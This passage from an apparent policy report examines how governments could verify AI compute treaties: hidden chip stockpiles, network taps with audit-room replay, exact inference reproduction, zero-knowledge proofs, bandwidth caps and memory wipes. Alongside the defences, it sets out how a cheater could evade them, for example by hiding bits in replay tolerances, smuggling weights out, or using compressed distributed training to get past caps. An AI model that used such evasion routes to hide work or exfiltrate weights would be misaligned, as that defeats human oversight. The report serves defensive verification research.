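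Inspectors can use a number like this to plan random visits. Suppose a government spreads 20,000 chips over ten of a thousand possible sites. If inspectors always recognise a hidden cluster when they visit and the owner can't move it in time, 67 random visits give them an even chance of finding at least one, and about 200 give them a 90% chance. The government in the earlier example, which valued a secret run at $20 billion, would be deterred by a 20% chance of detection, and that takes 22 visits. Smaller clusters could be hidden in many more places, but the government would also need more of them. The same chips would occupy 1,250 sites in groups of 16.

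Customs and financial records work best for catching private dealers. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes buyers hiding restricted chips in large mixed orders. In the largest known case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of selling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators and reporters have detected about a quarter of such diversion, with a range of 10% to 80%. Journalists found dozens of dealers because dealers have to advertise for customers. A government moving its own chips would not have to advertise, so the detection rate could be much lower.

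People who work on a secret project can reveal activity that satellites cannot detect. Wasil and colleagues cite the reward scheme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million out of a $415 million settlement. Rewards are less useful if a state can stop its staff from contacting anyone abroad, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors also interview employees regularly in person. Interviews work at declared laboratories, where inspectors can find the staff, and might reveal that some of the best researchers have left for jobs nobody will discuss.

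Estimates differ on how large a hidden site could be. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents and that those above 100,000 would be hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* also describes a site of 100,000 as difficult to conceal, but does not rule one out with full confidence. These figures rest on judgement, because no one has run a public test in which one team hides a cluster and another looks for it.

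### How much could stay hidden

Plan A predicts that the United States and China would trace about 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and the two countries should be able to find the rest through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The remaining 1.5% is close to the pessimistic end of Plan A's more detailed estimate. Its covert-project supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, while the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The supplement estimates an 80% chance that China then obtains between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 0.5%, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, whose author thinks an American project could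 probably divert a similar share but has studied that case less closely.

These figures are low compared with today's gaps, which are about 5% in public ownership records and 3% from smuggling. The difference may be reasonable, since the deal would give auditors access that today's researchers lack. But the estimate then depends on chip companies in both countries cooperating fully and on diversion beginning only a year before the deal, when a government that expected one could start sooner.

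This example assumes a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the figure at the end of 2025. The table shows how long the hidden chips would need for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the old US reporting threshold, and for one ten times larger. As before, each chip runs at 30% of a peak of 990 trillion operations a second.

| Hidden share | Hidden chips | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
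|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 13 days | 130 days |
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 39 days | 13 months |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 6.5 months | 5.3 years |

The estimated training time depends heavily on the assumptions about the chips. The study of grid monitoring assumes 40% utilisation and a less precise number format, in which an H100 is twice as fast. With those assumptions, 20,000 chips could complete the larger run in two years instead of five. Even with the assumptions that give five years, they would pass the MIRI agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days. An agreement that bans training at that level needs a far more complete inventory than one that aims only to keep secret projects well behind the leaders.

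The same hidden percentage also amounts to more computing power as the world builds more chips. In Plan A's scenario, the stock reaches about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. A hidden 0.1% would then be 200,000 chips, and a hidden 1.5% would be three million, which could perform 10²⁷ operations in 13 days. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* acknowledges that verifiers have to account for a larger share of the total each year to rule out a fixed amount of hidden compute.

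### Why a secret project might take a decade

Plan A estimates that a secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, even if its hidden chips could finish a large training run within months. The project would need longer because it would have to develop AI much more capable than any that existed at the time of the deal, which takes a long series of experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run.

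In their model, compute largely determines how fast this research goes. The scenario gives the secret project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while around 100 million are used for AI research worldwide. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the authors puts the project's compute at about a thirtieth of what each leading company had before the deal. If research speed were proportional to compute, the project would need ten years to match four months of a leading company's work. The model is more complicated than that, but the calculation shows how a shortage of chips can make months of research take years.

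The model then adds what the project could learn from others. Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that about 38% of all progress would leak to secret projects in a usable form. Strict secrecy would cut this to about 7%, but regulators and outside researchers would then see almost nothing. Plan A instead restricts new algorithms and makes most of its legal progress by adding chips, which a secret project can't copy.

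The authors are not very sure of the result. They report that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that further work could improve the analysis a lot. They would also be much more worried if the deal came after AI had already begun to speed up its own development sharply, because a secret project would then start with better tools and have less left to discover.

They may also be wrong about how much compute a breakthrough needs. A reader asked whether the model allows for a secret project that develops a more brain-like design and scales it up. The author replied that sudden improvements that need far less compute than the leaders use seem rare, and that people have long tried and failed to build brain-like designs. This is a fair argument from past experience, but for most of that time capable AI systems weren't available to help with the search.

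The same author estimates about a 10% chance that a secret project would match top human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates about a 20% chance of a broader outcome, in which a secret project overtakes the legal ones or comes close enough to force them to respond. Neither figure is low for an event that could undo the agreement.

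### If the inventory is wrong

No check inside a declared data centre can detect training on chips that are missing from this inventory. If 1.5% of the 20 million chips are missing, making those checks extremely precise would also add little. A 1% tolerance at all the declared sites would leave the work of 197,000 chips unexplained, which is less than the 300,000 missing chips could do.

Defenders of verification reply that a hidden project has to stay hidden for a long time. If it needs ten years and the other side has an independent 15% chance of discovering it each year, the total chance of discovery is about 80%. Chips also fail, and if most of the hidden ones wore out within five years, the project would need replacements from plants where inspectors count every chip. The verifier can also demand an inspection at short notice when satellite images or an informant point to a particular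 building.

A cheat could respond by spreading the training over many small sites, each too small to attract attention. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of detection methods would very likely expose such an operation. Each extra site needs a power supply, a network connection and people to maintain it, so each adds a small risk of detection. This argument is strongest when the project needs tens of thousands of chips for years, and weaker if better algorithms reduce the number of chips to a few hundred.

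## Recording data-centre traffic and re-running samples

An inventory shows where the chips are, but not whether people are using them to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a way to check in a 2026 working draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Devices would record everything that enters and leaves the data centre, the verifier would receive only hashes of the recording, and computers in a sealed room on the site would re-run a random sample of the work. Engineers already use most of the parts for other purposes, but nobody has tested the complete system against a hostile state.

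### Following one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request reaches the data centre encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it. A network tap then copies the request on its way to the AI chips, and the same tap later copies the summary on its way out. The tap treats the contract in the same way as the file transfers and other customers' messages around it, because it does not interpret what it copies. It divides the whole stream into groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data, and calculates a hash of each group.

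The tap sends the hash to the verifier along an optical fibre. An *optical splitter*, made of glass fibres fused together, divides the light so that a second copy goes to the prover. The prover calculates the same hash from its own recording and can see that the tap sent nothing else. The verifier now holds a hash commitment that would expose any later change to the recording.

The prover keeps the full recording and writes a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each request. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a year of traffic from a data centre with 100,000 chips would take up about 1,260 petabytes, even with very wasteful formatting. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

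Later, the verifier picks a hash at random, in this case the summary's. The verifier sends this challenge over a one-way link into the *audit room*, a sealed computing environment inside the prover's site that could be as small as three server racks. The prover must supply the contract, the summary, the model's weights and details of how the chips ran the model. If it can't produce data that matches the hash, it fails the challenge.

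The computers in the audit room then *replay* the request, running the recorded computation again to see whether it gives the recorded output. At least three separate systems take part, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each compares the data with the hash, runs the model on the contract and compares the result with the recorded summary. Each then checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the agreement permits this use, which may require an AI program to read the text.

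If the systems agree, they send a short signed verdict out of the room over another split fibre, where both governments can see it. By default, the verdict contains little more than the hash and a pass result. The contract, the summary and the weights stay in the building. If the systems disagree, they send no verdict and the two sides investigate.

Because the prover keeps the recordings, the verifier can re-examine old traffic as inspection software improves. A government that cheats today would therefore have to hide its work from software developed later.

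### Why neither side has to trust the other's electronics

A simpler system would put a secure chip in every server to report what the server ran, but both governments would have to trust that chip, and they have good reasons not to. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering only the traces of other elements that engineers add to silicon. The change added no circuitry and was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

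Nuclear arms control has the same problem. According to Cankaya's draft, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would trust to check warheads, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One such system, CIVET, analyses radiation from a warhead on deliberately simple hardware and shows inspectors only a "go" or "no-go" result. The draft quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. An AI server is far more complicated than a radiation detector, so one that both sides trust is unlikely to be built soon.

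Under Cankaya's design, each side therefore needs to trust only its own devices, and can check the output of the other side's. The verifier's tap handles customers' messages, which would worry any prover, but the prover can inspect everything that leaves the tap. A malicious tap might still hide a signal in the timing or wavelength of its light, so the prover adds a relay that converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at times the tap can't control. The relay could in turn alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's own device.

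The two sides need to jointly inspect only the splitters, one-way links and enclosures. These parts contain no reprogrammable logic, and an inspector can remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

Replay is harder to secure, because it needs fast AI chips that even their owner can't fully trust. Cankaya's solution is to have a small, trusted device send the inputs to the fast chip, withhold the recorded answer, and compare that answer with the chip's output. A sabotaged chip that has no access to the recorded answer can pass only by doing the calculation correctly.

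The prover could also try to smuggle results past the tap in packet header fields, such as port numbers, that the sender can fill in almost freely. In the device designed by Cankaya and colleagues, the tap overwrites these fields with random numbers. To generate them, each side commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

The verifier could try to work out the messages from their hashes. If each hash covered a single *token*, a word or part of a word, the verifier could hash all roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and look up the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin could recover meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. To prevent this, they suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together.

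The verifier can still learn one bit of information by deliberately making its computer in the audit room give a wrong result, because the verdict will then be missing. The parties would have to agree on how many such faults they will tolerate. The audit room needs much stricter guarding than the rest of the site, because its computers handle weights and customers' data, and leaking even a few bits could matter. Elsewhere, the aim is to stop the prover from getting large results out. At a kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. Cankaya thinks that guards, shielding, radio jammers and filters on the power lines could push hidden channels below that rate, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a data centre.

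Harack and colleagues also look for ways to process secret data so that an outsider can check the work. Their "digital perimeters", like Cankaya's taps, commit to the traffic of a whole cluster. Their mutually verified data centre relies more on a site that both sides have checked. One such shared site could audit records from many data centres, which would leave fewer rooms to guard. But the records would have to be sent there, and both sides would have to accept the machines inside. In Cankaya's design, by contrast, confidential data never leaves the prover's building, even in encrypted form.

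The taps themselves should be cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, because traffic with the outside world is light compared with traffic between the chips. Taps on the internal links would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, and would probably have to sample the traffic instead of recording all of it. The German stock exchange already uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its traffic, which shows that the hardware can keep up with fast networks. However, an exchange monitoring its own network faces a much easier security problem than two rival governments would.

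### How many samples are enough

If a share *p* of the records is false, a single random check has a chance of 1 − *p* of missing the fraud. The chance that *n* checks all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A verifier usually wants to work backwards from *n* checks without a failure to how much cheating is still possible. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the share *p* at which *n* clean checks would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

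| Checks without a failure | Largest bad share still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a bad share of 1% | Chance of catching a bad share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.996% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

With 300 checks, a prover who falsifies 1% of its records has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of escaping detection, or about 5%. With 10,000 checks, a prover who falsifies only 3 in 10,000 records, or 0.03%, has about the same chance. The total number of records doesn't affect this calculation, so a data centre that handles ten billion requests a day needs no more checks than one that handles ten million. This is why the audit room can be so small.

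The formula holds only if the verifier chooses the samples after the prover has committed to the records, and the prover cannot predict the choice. Each check must also recognise a false record. If replay exposes only half of the false records it tests, the verifier needs twice as many checks. If records differ greatly in size, the verifier should choose them in proportion to the computation they describe. Otherwise, a month-long training run could appear as one record among billions of short chats and almost never be chosen.

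In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 1% is the work of 2,000 chips. If these are H100s running at 30% of their peak speed and the verifier makes only 300 checks in a month, up to 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations could go undetected, which is more than the largest training run the MIRI agreement allows. With 10,000 checks, the amount that could go undetected falls to the work of 60 chips, or about 4.6 × 10²² operations, which is still enough for a run that would need approval under that agreement. Making 300 checks every day is far better than 300 a month, because thirty clean days amount to 9,000 checks.

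These limits also apply only to recorded work. A tap at the edge of the site can record the results of a secret job as they leave, but it can't stop the job from running. The chips might do hidden work between requests and store the results inside the building. To find such work, the verifier must compare the recorded computation with the chips' capacity, as in the March example. The accuracy of that comparison may limit the system more than the number of samples does, because checking more samples reduces 3/*n* but doesn't show what the chips did between requests.

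### Making a replay match

Replay gives a clear pass or fail only if an honest rerun produces exactly the same output. AI chips often seem unable to do this, because they round their results and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds the result to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model does billions of such additions, and a tiny difference can occasionally change which word it chooses, which may then change every later word.

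If a verifier accepts small differences between recorded responses and their re-runs, a cheating prover could hide information in them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues developed a framework for checking model responses that greatly reduces how much can be hidden this way but doesn't eliminate it. From their results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token, compared with about 17 bits without checking. For a fleet of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the whole fleet is busy and the prover controls every answer, but Cankaya and colleagues still regard this as by far the largest leak in their design.

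Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the chip divides up its additions. Cankaya ran several families of models on rented Nvidia chips with ordinary software. The outputs were bit-for-bit identical whenever the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips stayed the same. Two A100 chips from different cloud companies gave the same results. The contents of the other requests in the batch did not affect the output.

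The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Switching software removed the problem for one of these models.

A prover would therefore need to record its chip type, weights, software and division of work, which rarely change. It would also need to record one number at each step, the batch size. The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. At a length of 4,000 tokens, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values tested in one part of Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

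The rounding errors can then help show whether a prover secretly added its own request to a batch. The extra request would make the batch larger than the recorded size, which would usually change the errors in the other answers. This check can miss an added request, because some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results.

Another option is to use software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. Cankaya reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, lost about 20% of its throughput by doing this, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes the slowdown for its V4 models as minimal. The difference suggests that the slowdown depends mainly on how much work engineers put into the software. But with such software, a verifier can't infer the batch size from the outputs alone, so one who wants to detect extra requests might prefer ordinary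 software and a good log.

The audits themselves need little computing. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, replaying 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do this in a day, or at least thirty processors if they had to imitate the rounding of AI chips. Checking 3,200 requests would give a 96% chance of catching a prover that falsified 0.1% of its records.

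DiFR, another published replay test, allows for differences between reruns and analyses them statistically. It processes a recorded answer in one pass, which is faster than generating it again word by word. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, DiFR can determine with high confidence whether a given model produced the answer as claimed, and can detect when a provider used a more heavily compressed version. This may be enough for a verifier who only wants to know which model ran, but one who is worried about smuggled data needs exact replay.

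Exact replay has so far worked best in small tests. Cankaya's imitation program covers only Nvidia chips and has not yet reproduced a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token uses only some of the weights. Most leading systems use this design. Software updates can also break a match. Moving between two major versions of Nvidia's software changed some internal values by 1% to 5%, so the verifier would have to keep a working copy of every version the prover had used for as long as the records could be challenged.

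### Telling training from inference

If an agreement allows only models from an approved list, every sampled output must be reproducible from the recorded input, an approved program and a set of weights whose hash is on the list. Training produces new weights and *gradients*, the adjustments that change weights. If either left a monitored group of chips, the tap would record data that no approved program could reproduce.

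The size of the group therefore matters. According to Cankaya's draft, a tap could surround as few as several hundred inference chips, because they can answer a request without help from the rest of the building. Chips in a large training run have to exchange gradients constantly, so with groups this small they would have to send gradients through the taps. A tap around the whole building would not record this exchange.

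An approved list works less well if companies change their programs every week or refuse to show them to anyone. The verifier then has to judge unfamiliar code, and a prover could disguise a training program as something else. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026), Daniel Reuter and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require reading the code. They argue that inference can be *compartmentalised*, or divided into small independent jobs, but that frontier training can't.

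Each job must be reproducible from a frozen copy of the model and its program, a limited amount of recorded input and a limited amount of computation. An ordinary request fits easily within these limits, since even a million tokens of text take only about two megabytes. A training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much input and far more computation.

A cheater might divide the training run into steps small enough to pass, but each step would need the weights and other data carried over from the previous one. The frozen copy does not contain these, so they would count as input. For a model with a trillion parameters, they total ten terabytes or more, about five million times the size of the text in the example.

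Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their test during a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to evade detection. This is plausible because, although engineers can compress weights and gradients, to pass they would have to shrink them by a factor of millions or find a way to train without transmitting them. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* builds on the same idea but replaces replay with bandwidth caps and random routing of requests.

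A data centre that does only inference can still contribute to training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks and its developer trains it on the results. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of this process is inference. A declared data centre could use an approved model to generate millions of attempts and send them to a hidden site, where far fewer chips would do the actual training. Replay would confirm that the approved model produced every attempt, but it would expose the scheme only if the hidden site sent the improved weights back to the declared one, or if the audit room also checked what the requests were for.

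Agreements that allow some training, such as Plan A, also need a way to replay it. The verifier could take the weights saved at one point in a run, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the weights saved later. This takes many more chips than replaying a conversation, and the taps have to capture the much heavier traffic between the chips. The arithmetic is also harder to reproduce exactly, because some training software adds numbers in the order they arrive, which can vary between runs. DeepSeek uses reproducible alternatives, but *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in heavily optimised systems. Its method for checking outsourced training instead compares gradients and tolerates differences within a range set by experiment, which again leaves some room for cheating.

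### Zero-knowledge proofs

The audit room requires the prover to let the verifier's computers handle its weights and its customers' messages, even if the data can't leave. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, would avoid this. Here the statement would be that the model with a certain hash produced a certain answer. The prover translates the model's calculations into a very long list of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the values, and a prover who changed any step would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

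The proof can hide the weights, the request and all the intermediate results. Most current systems don't hide the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, because the equations depend on it. *Sable* (2026), which presents a new proof system for language models, notes that anyone can check such a proof at any later time without the weights. A third country could therefore confirm a result without entering the data centre. But a proof that a model produced an answer doesn't show whether the request was for a permitted purpose. To show that, the prover would also have to prove the output of a second program that read the request.

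The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proofs. In the best-known measurement, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At 30% of the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, the pass itself would take about 0.6 seconds, so the proof took roughly 1,400 times as long. An older system, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with only 81 million parameters.

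Proving every answer this way would take too much computation, but the verifier can ask for proofs of a random sample after the answers have gone out. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* calculates how much computation this would take for a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, so a hundred chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, can produce almost 11,000. If none of the proofs fails, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests were falsely reported.

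In zkLLM's tests, the time per proof grew roughly with the square root of the model's size, but nobody has measured it for a model 100 times larger. If the trend held, such a model would need ten times as long per proof, and the same hundred chips could rule out a bad share above 0.28%. If the time instead grew in proportion to the model's size, those chips could rule out only a bad share above about 2.8%, and the prover would need a thousand chips, still only 0.5% of the fleet, to get back to 0.28%. The common objection that these proofs take too much computation is therefore much weaker when the verifier needs only a sample.

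A more serious difficulty is that the proof may not cover the same calculation the server performed. Proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions. zkLLM converts the model to whole numbers, which barely affects its quality but can change individual answers. The proof then confirms the converted model's output, which may not match the hash from the tap. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves randomly chosen parts of a calculation for models with up to 70 billion parameters, acknowledges that a proof that its standard version of a model gives a certain result is not evidence that a server ran the original version earlier.

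Companies could close this gap by serving customers with the same whole-number version that they use in the proofs, which would mean changing their products. The other option is to include every rounding step of the original chip in the proof, which would require more computation and which Cankaya regards as an open problem.

The computation needed for a proof also depends on how much of a conversation it covers. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. If the verifier challenges a single token late in a long conversation, the prover may have to prove the processing of everything before it, which could take thousands of times more computation. The prover could avoid this by committing to its intermediate results at every step and proving only the step in question, but it would then have to store or reproduce far more data. zkLLM's figure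 covers all 2,048 tokens in one pass. A server does slightly different arithmetic when it generates them one by one, so proving a single pass does not give exact replay either.

Some checks take much less computation than proving the whole calculation, but they provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the prover commit to the value of every artificial neuron in the network. The verifier then traces a random path from the output back to the input and checks that each value on the path follows from the values that fed into it. A path covers only a tiny part of a large network, so a cheat who altered a few values might pass many tests.

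Researchers disagree most about training. *OVIG* describes current proof systems as costly and hard to deploy at scale for routine training of large models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) takes the opposite view. A demonstration on a large training run could settle this if it used the chips' normal arithmetic and reported the full extra cost. A developer might accept adding a few per cent to the cost of a training run that already costs billions of dollars, but would probably resist doubling it.

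## Restricting hardware so that large training runs are slow

Replay and cryptographic proofs require a prover to account for particular pieces of work. Governments could also agree to modify the hardware so that training a large model on it would take impractically long, whatever software its owner installed. Most of these restrictions would let the prover keep its weights and its customers' messages private.

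### Two networks

AI chips sit in racks, and one common Nvidia design holds 72 chips per rack. A typical AI data centre connects its racks with two separate networks. The *back-end network* links the chips to each other and carries the gradients they exchange during training. The *front-end network* connects the racks to the outside world and carries users' requests, the answers and, occasionally, a new model.

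In training, many copies of a model learn from different data and normally have to combine their gradients before any of them can take the next step. In inference, each copy answers its own requests independently. Plan A therefore proposes removing the back-end network from data centres that do only inference. Some companies use that network to move a model's stored calculations about a conversation between racks, so they would have to rewrite part of their software.

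Removing the back-end network would not be enough, because the front-end network is also fast. By a rough estimate, a rack can send 4 terabytes a second over the back-end network and 1 terabyte a second over the front-end network. A full update to a model with a trillion one-byte parameters is 1 terabyte, so the front-end network could carry it in about a second.

The two sides would therefore also cap the speed of the front-end network. At 10 megabytes a second, the same update would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If a training step normally takes ten seconds, exchanging a full update after every step would make the run about 10,000 times slower.

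Inference needs much less bandwidth than training. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1 would produce about 1.4 megabytes of text a second. To train the same model, a group of chips would have to send and receive about 260,000 megabytes a second. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart singled out this difference as especially promising, giving the example of 128 chips that have fast connections to each other but very slow ones to anything else.

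Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed limiting traffic between servers to 1 megabyte a second, and tested the idea on two servers with two A100 chips each. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic a second, while answering text requests averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, still below the limit. Video generation needed less than that because the chips spent longer computing each clip before sending it.

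A busy commercial rack would need a higher cap than this small test suggests. Lucid Computing calculates that a rack whose users send it many images could take in 30 to 60 megabytes a second, and recommends a cap of 125 megabytes a second. A higher cap interferes less with honest customers but also slows training proportionally less.

The cap would also delay legitimate new models, since a trillion-parameter model would take the same 28 hours to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading it first onto a server that the verifier trusts. That server would check that the agreement allows the model and then send it on at full speed.

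A verifier can enforce a cap without reading any traffic, so the traffic can all stay encrypted. But in the test, the monitoring program ran on the monitored machines, and a prover could easily have made it report false numbers. A treaty would need a separate limiter that both sides could inspect. As a step towards one, Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has built a prototype that limits each server tray's traffic with a programmable network card, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin.

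### Training that communicates less

A prover could respond with a training method that needs less communication. DiLoCo, a method from 2023, lets each group of chips train its own copy of the model for many steps and then combine only the accumulated changes. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin's servers combined changes every 500 steps, their total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. Under a hard cap of 1 megabyte a second, each exchange would take more than four hours, even though their model has only 8 billion parameters.

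Newer methods also compress the changes. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, using chips from participants who could join and leave freely. Each participant trained for 30 steps before sharing its changes. It sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The participant kept what it had not sent and added it to the next round, so the information was delayed rather than lost.

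The table applies these figures to a trillion-parameter model under a cap of 10 megabytes a second. It assumes ten seconds per step and no computing during the transfer. The compressed update is 146 times smaller than one with four bytes per parameter.

| What each rack sends | Size | Time to send | Computing between transfers | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full update after every step | 1 TB | 28 hours | 10 seconds | About 10,000 times |
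| Full update every 30 steps | 1 TB | 28 hours | 5 minutes | About 330 times |
| Compressed update every 30 steps | 27 GB | 46 minutes | 5 minutes | About 10 times |

Slowing training only tenfold would be a serious weakness in a system meant to prevent it. Lowering the cap to 1 megabyte a second would raise the slowdown to about 90 times. Nobody has tried the method at the scale of a leading model. Covenant-72B's training run used at most 20 copies of the model at once, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which presents the training method behind it. A frontier run under these caps would need hundreds or thousands of racks, and combining so many separately trained copies might work less well. Covenant-72B took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half of what the MIRI agreement would allow and a two-hundredth of the old US reporting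 threshold.

It is also hard to tell how much the method lowers a model's quality. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in data and training recipes. A fair test would require training the same large model twice, once with each method.

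The tenfold figure may also be too low, because it includes only the time each rack takes to send its changes. In Covenant-72B, every participant also downloaded the other participants' changes. With 20 participants and a cap on both uploads and downloads, those downloads would take about 14 hours per round unless the prover found a way to combine the changes first.

Lucid Computing estimates a much larger slowdown, at least 350 times and more probably between 1,000 and 10,000, even with its looser cap. This is mainly because it considers a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size it assumes for today's leading models. Training one would take the fast memory of at least 36 racks, so DiLoCo and similar methods, which require each rack to hold its own copy of the model, would not work. The racks would have to pass intermediate results to each other within every step. Lucid's design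 makes this harder by sending each incoming request to a random rack, so a result would rarely reach the rack that needed it.

Lucid calculates that a trillion-parameter model needs only about 8 terabytes for training and would fit in one rack, so the tenfold estimate is more relevant to models of that size. Lucid accepts that its design gives weaker assurance for models smaller than today's largest and for entirely new training methods. It used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to produce the estimates, and it had not yet built the design when it published them.

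The design would also burden AI companies. An AI agent could no longer search the web or run code inside the rack. It would have to send out a short description of what it wanted, and a computer elsewhere would do the work and return the result as a new request. Because that request could go to any rack, it would have to include the whole conversation so far.

The slowdown the verifier needs depends on how many chips remain hidden. In the earlier example of 20 million chips, a hidden share of 0.5% is 100,000 chips. If the restrictions slowed training tenfold, the declared chips could still do as much training as two million unrestricted ones, supposing their owners used them for nothing else. With a 200-fold slowdown, they could do about as much as the hidden chips. Beyond about 1,000-fold, the hidden chips would do most of any secret training, so a tighter cap would achieve little.

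These calculations concern the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference and needs less communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that bandwidth limits might barely slow training unless they are combined with frequent memory wipes, very accurate replay or proof that declared work is using nearly all of the hardware.

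### Wiping the memory

A capped rack can still train a new model slowly if it saves its progress from one week to the next. A *memory wipe* prevents this by erasing everything the rack has stored and reloading only approved files.

If a verifier wipes each rack once a day, a rack that receives 10 megabytes a second can take in at most 864 gigabytes between wipes. That is enough for about 30 of the compressed updates, but they are useless without the model they modify, which the wipe deletes. Each compressed update is small, but after many rounds they have altered almost every parameter, so the prover would have to send the rack close to a terabyte to restore its progress. The next wipe would come before that transfer finished.

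To check that the memory has been wiped, the verifier makes the prover fill it with random-looking data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. Computer scientists call this a *proof of secure erasure*. If the prover has secretly kept other data in 1% of the memory, 300 such questions have about a 95% chance of exposing it.

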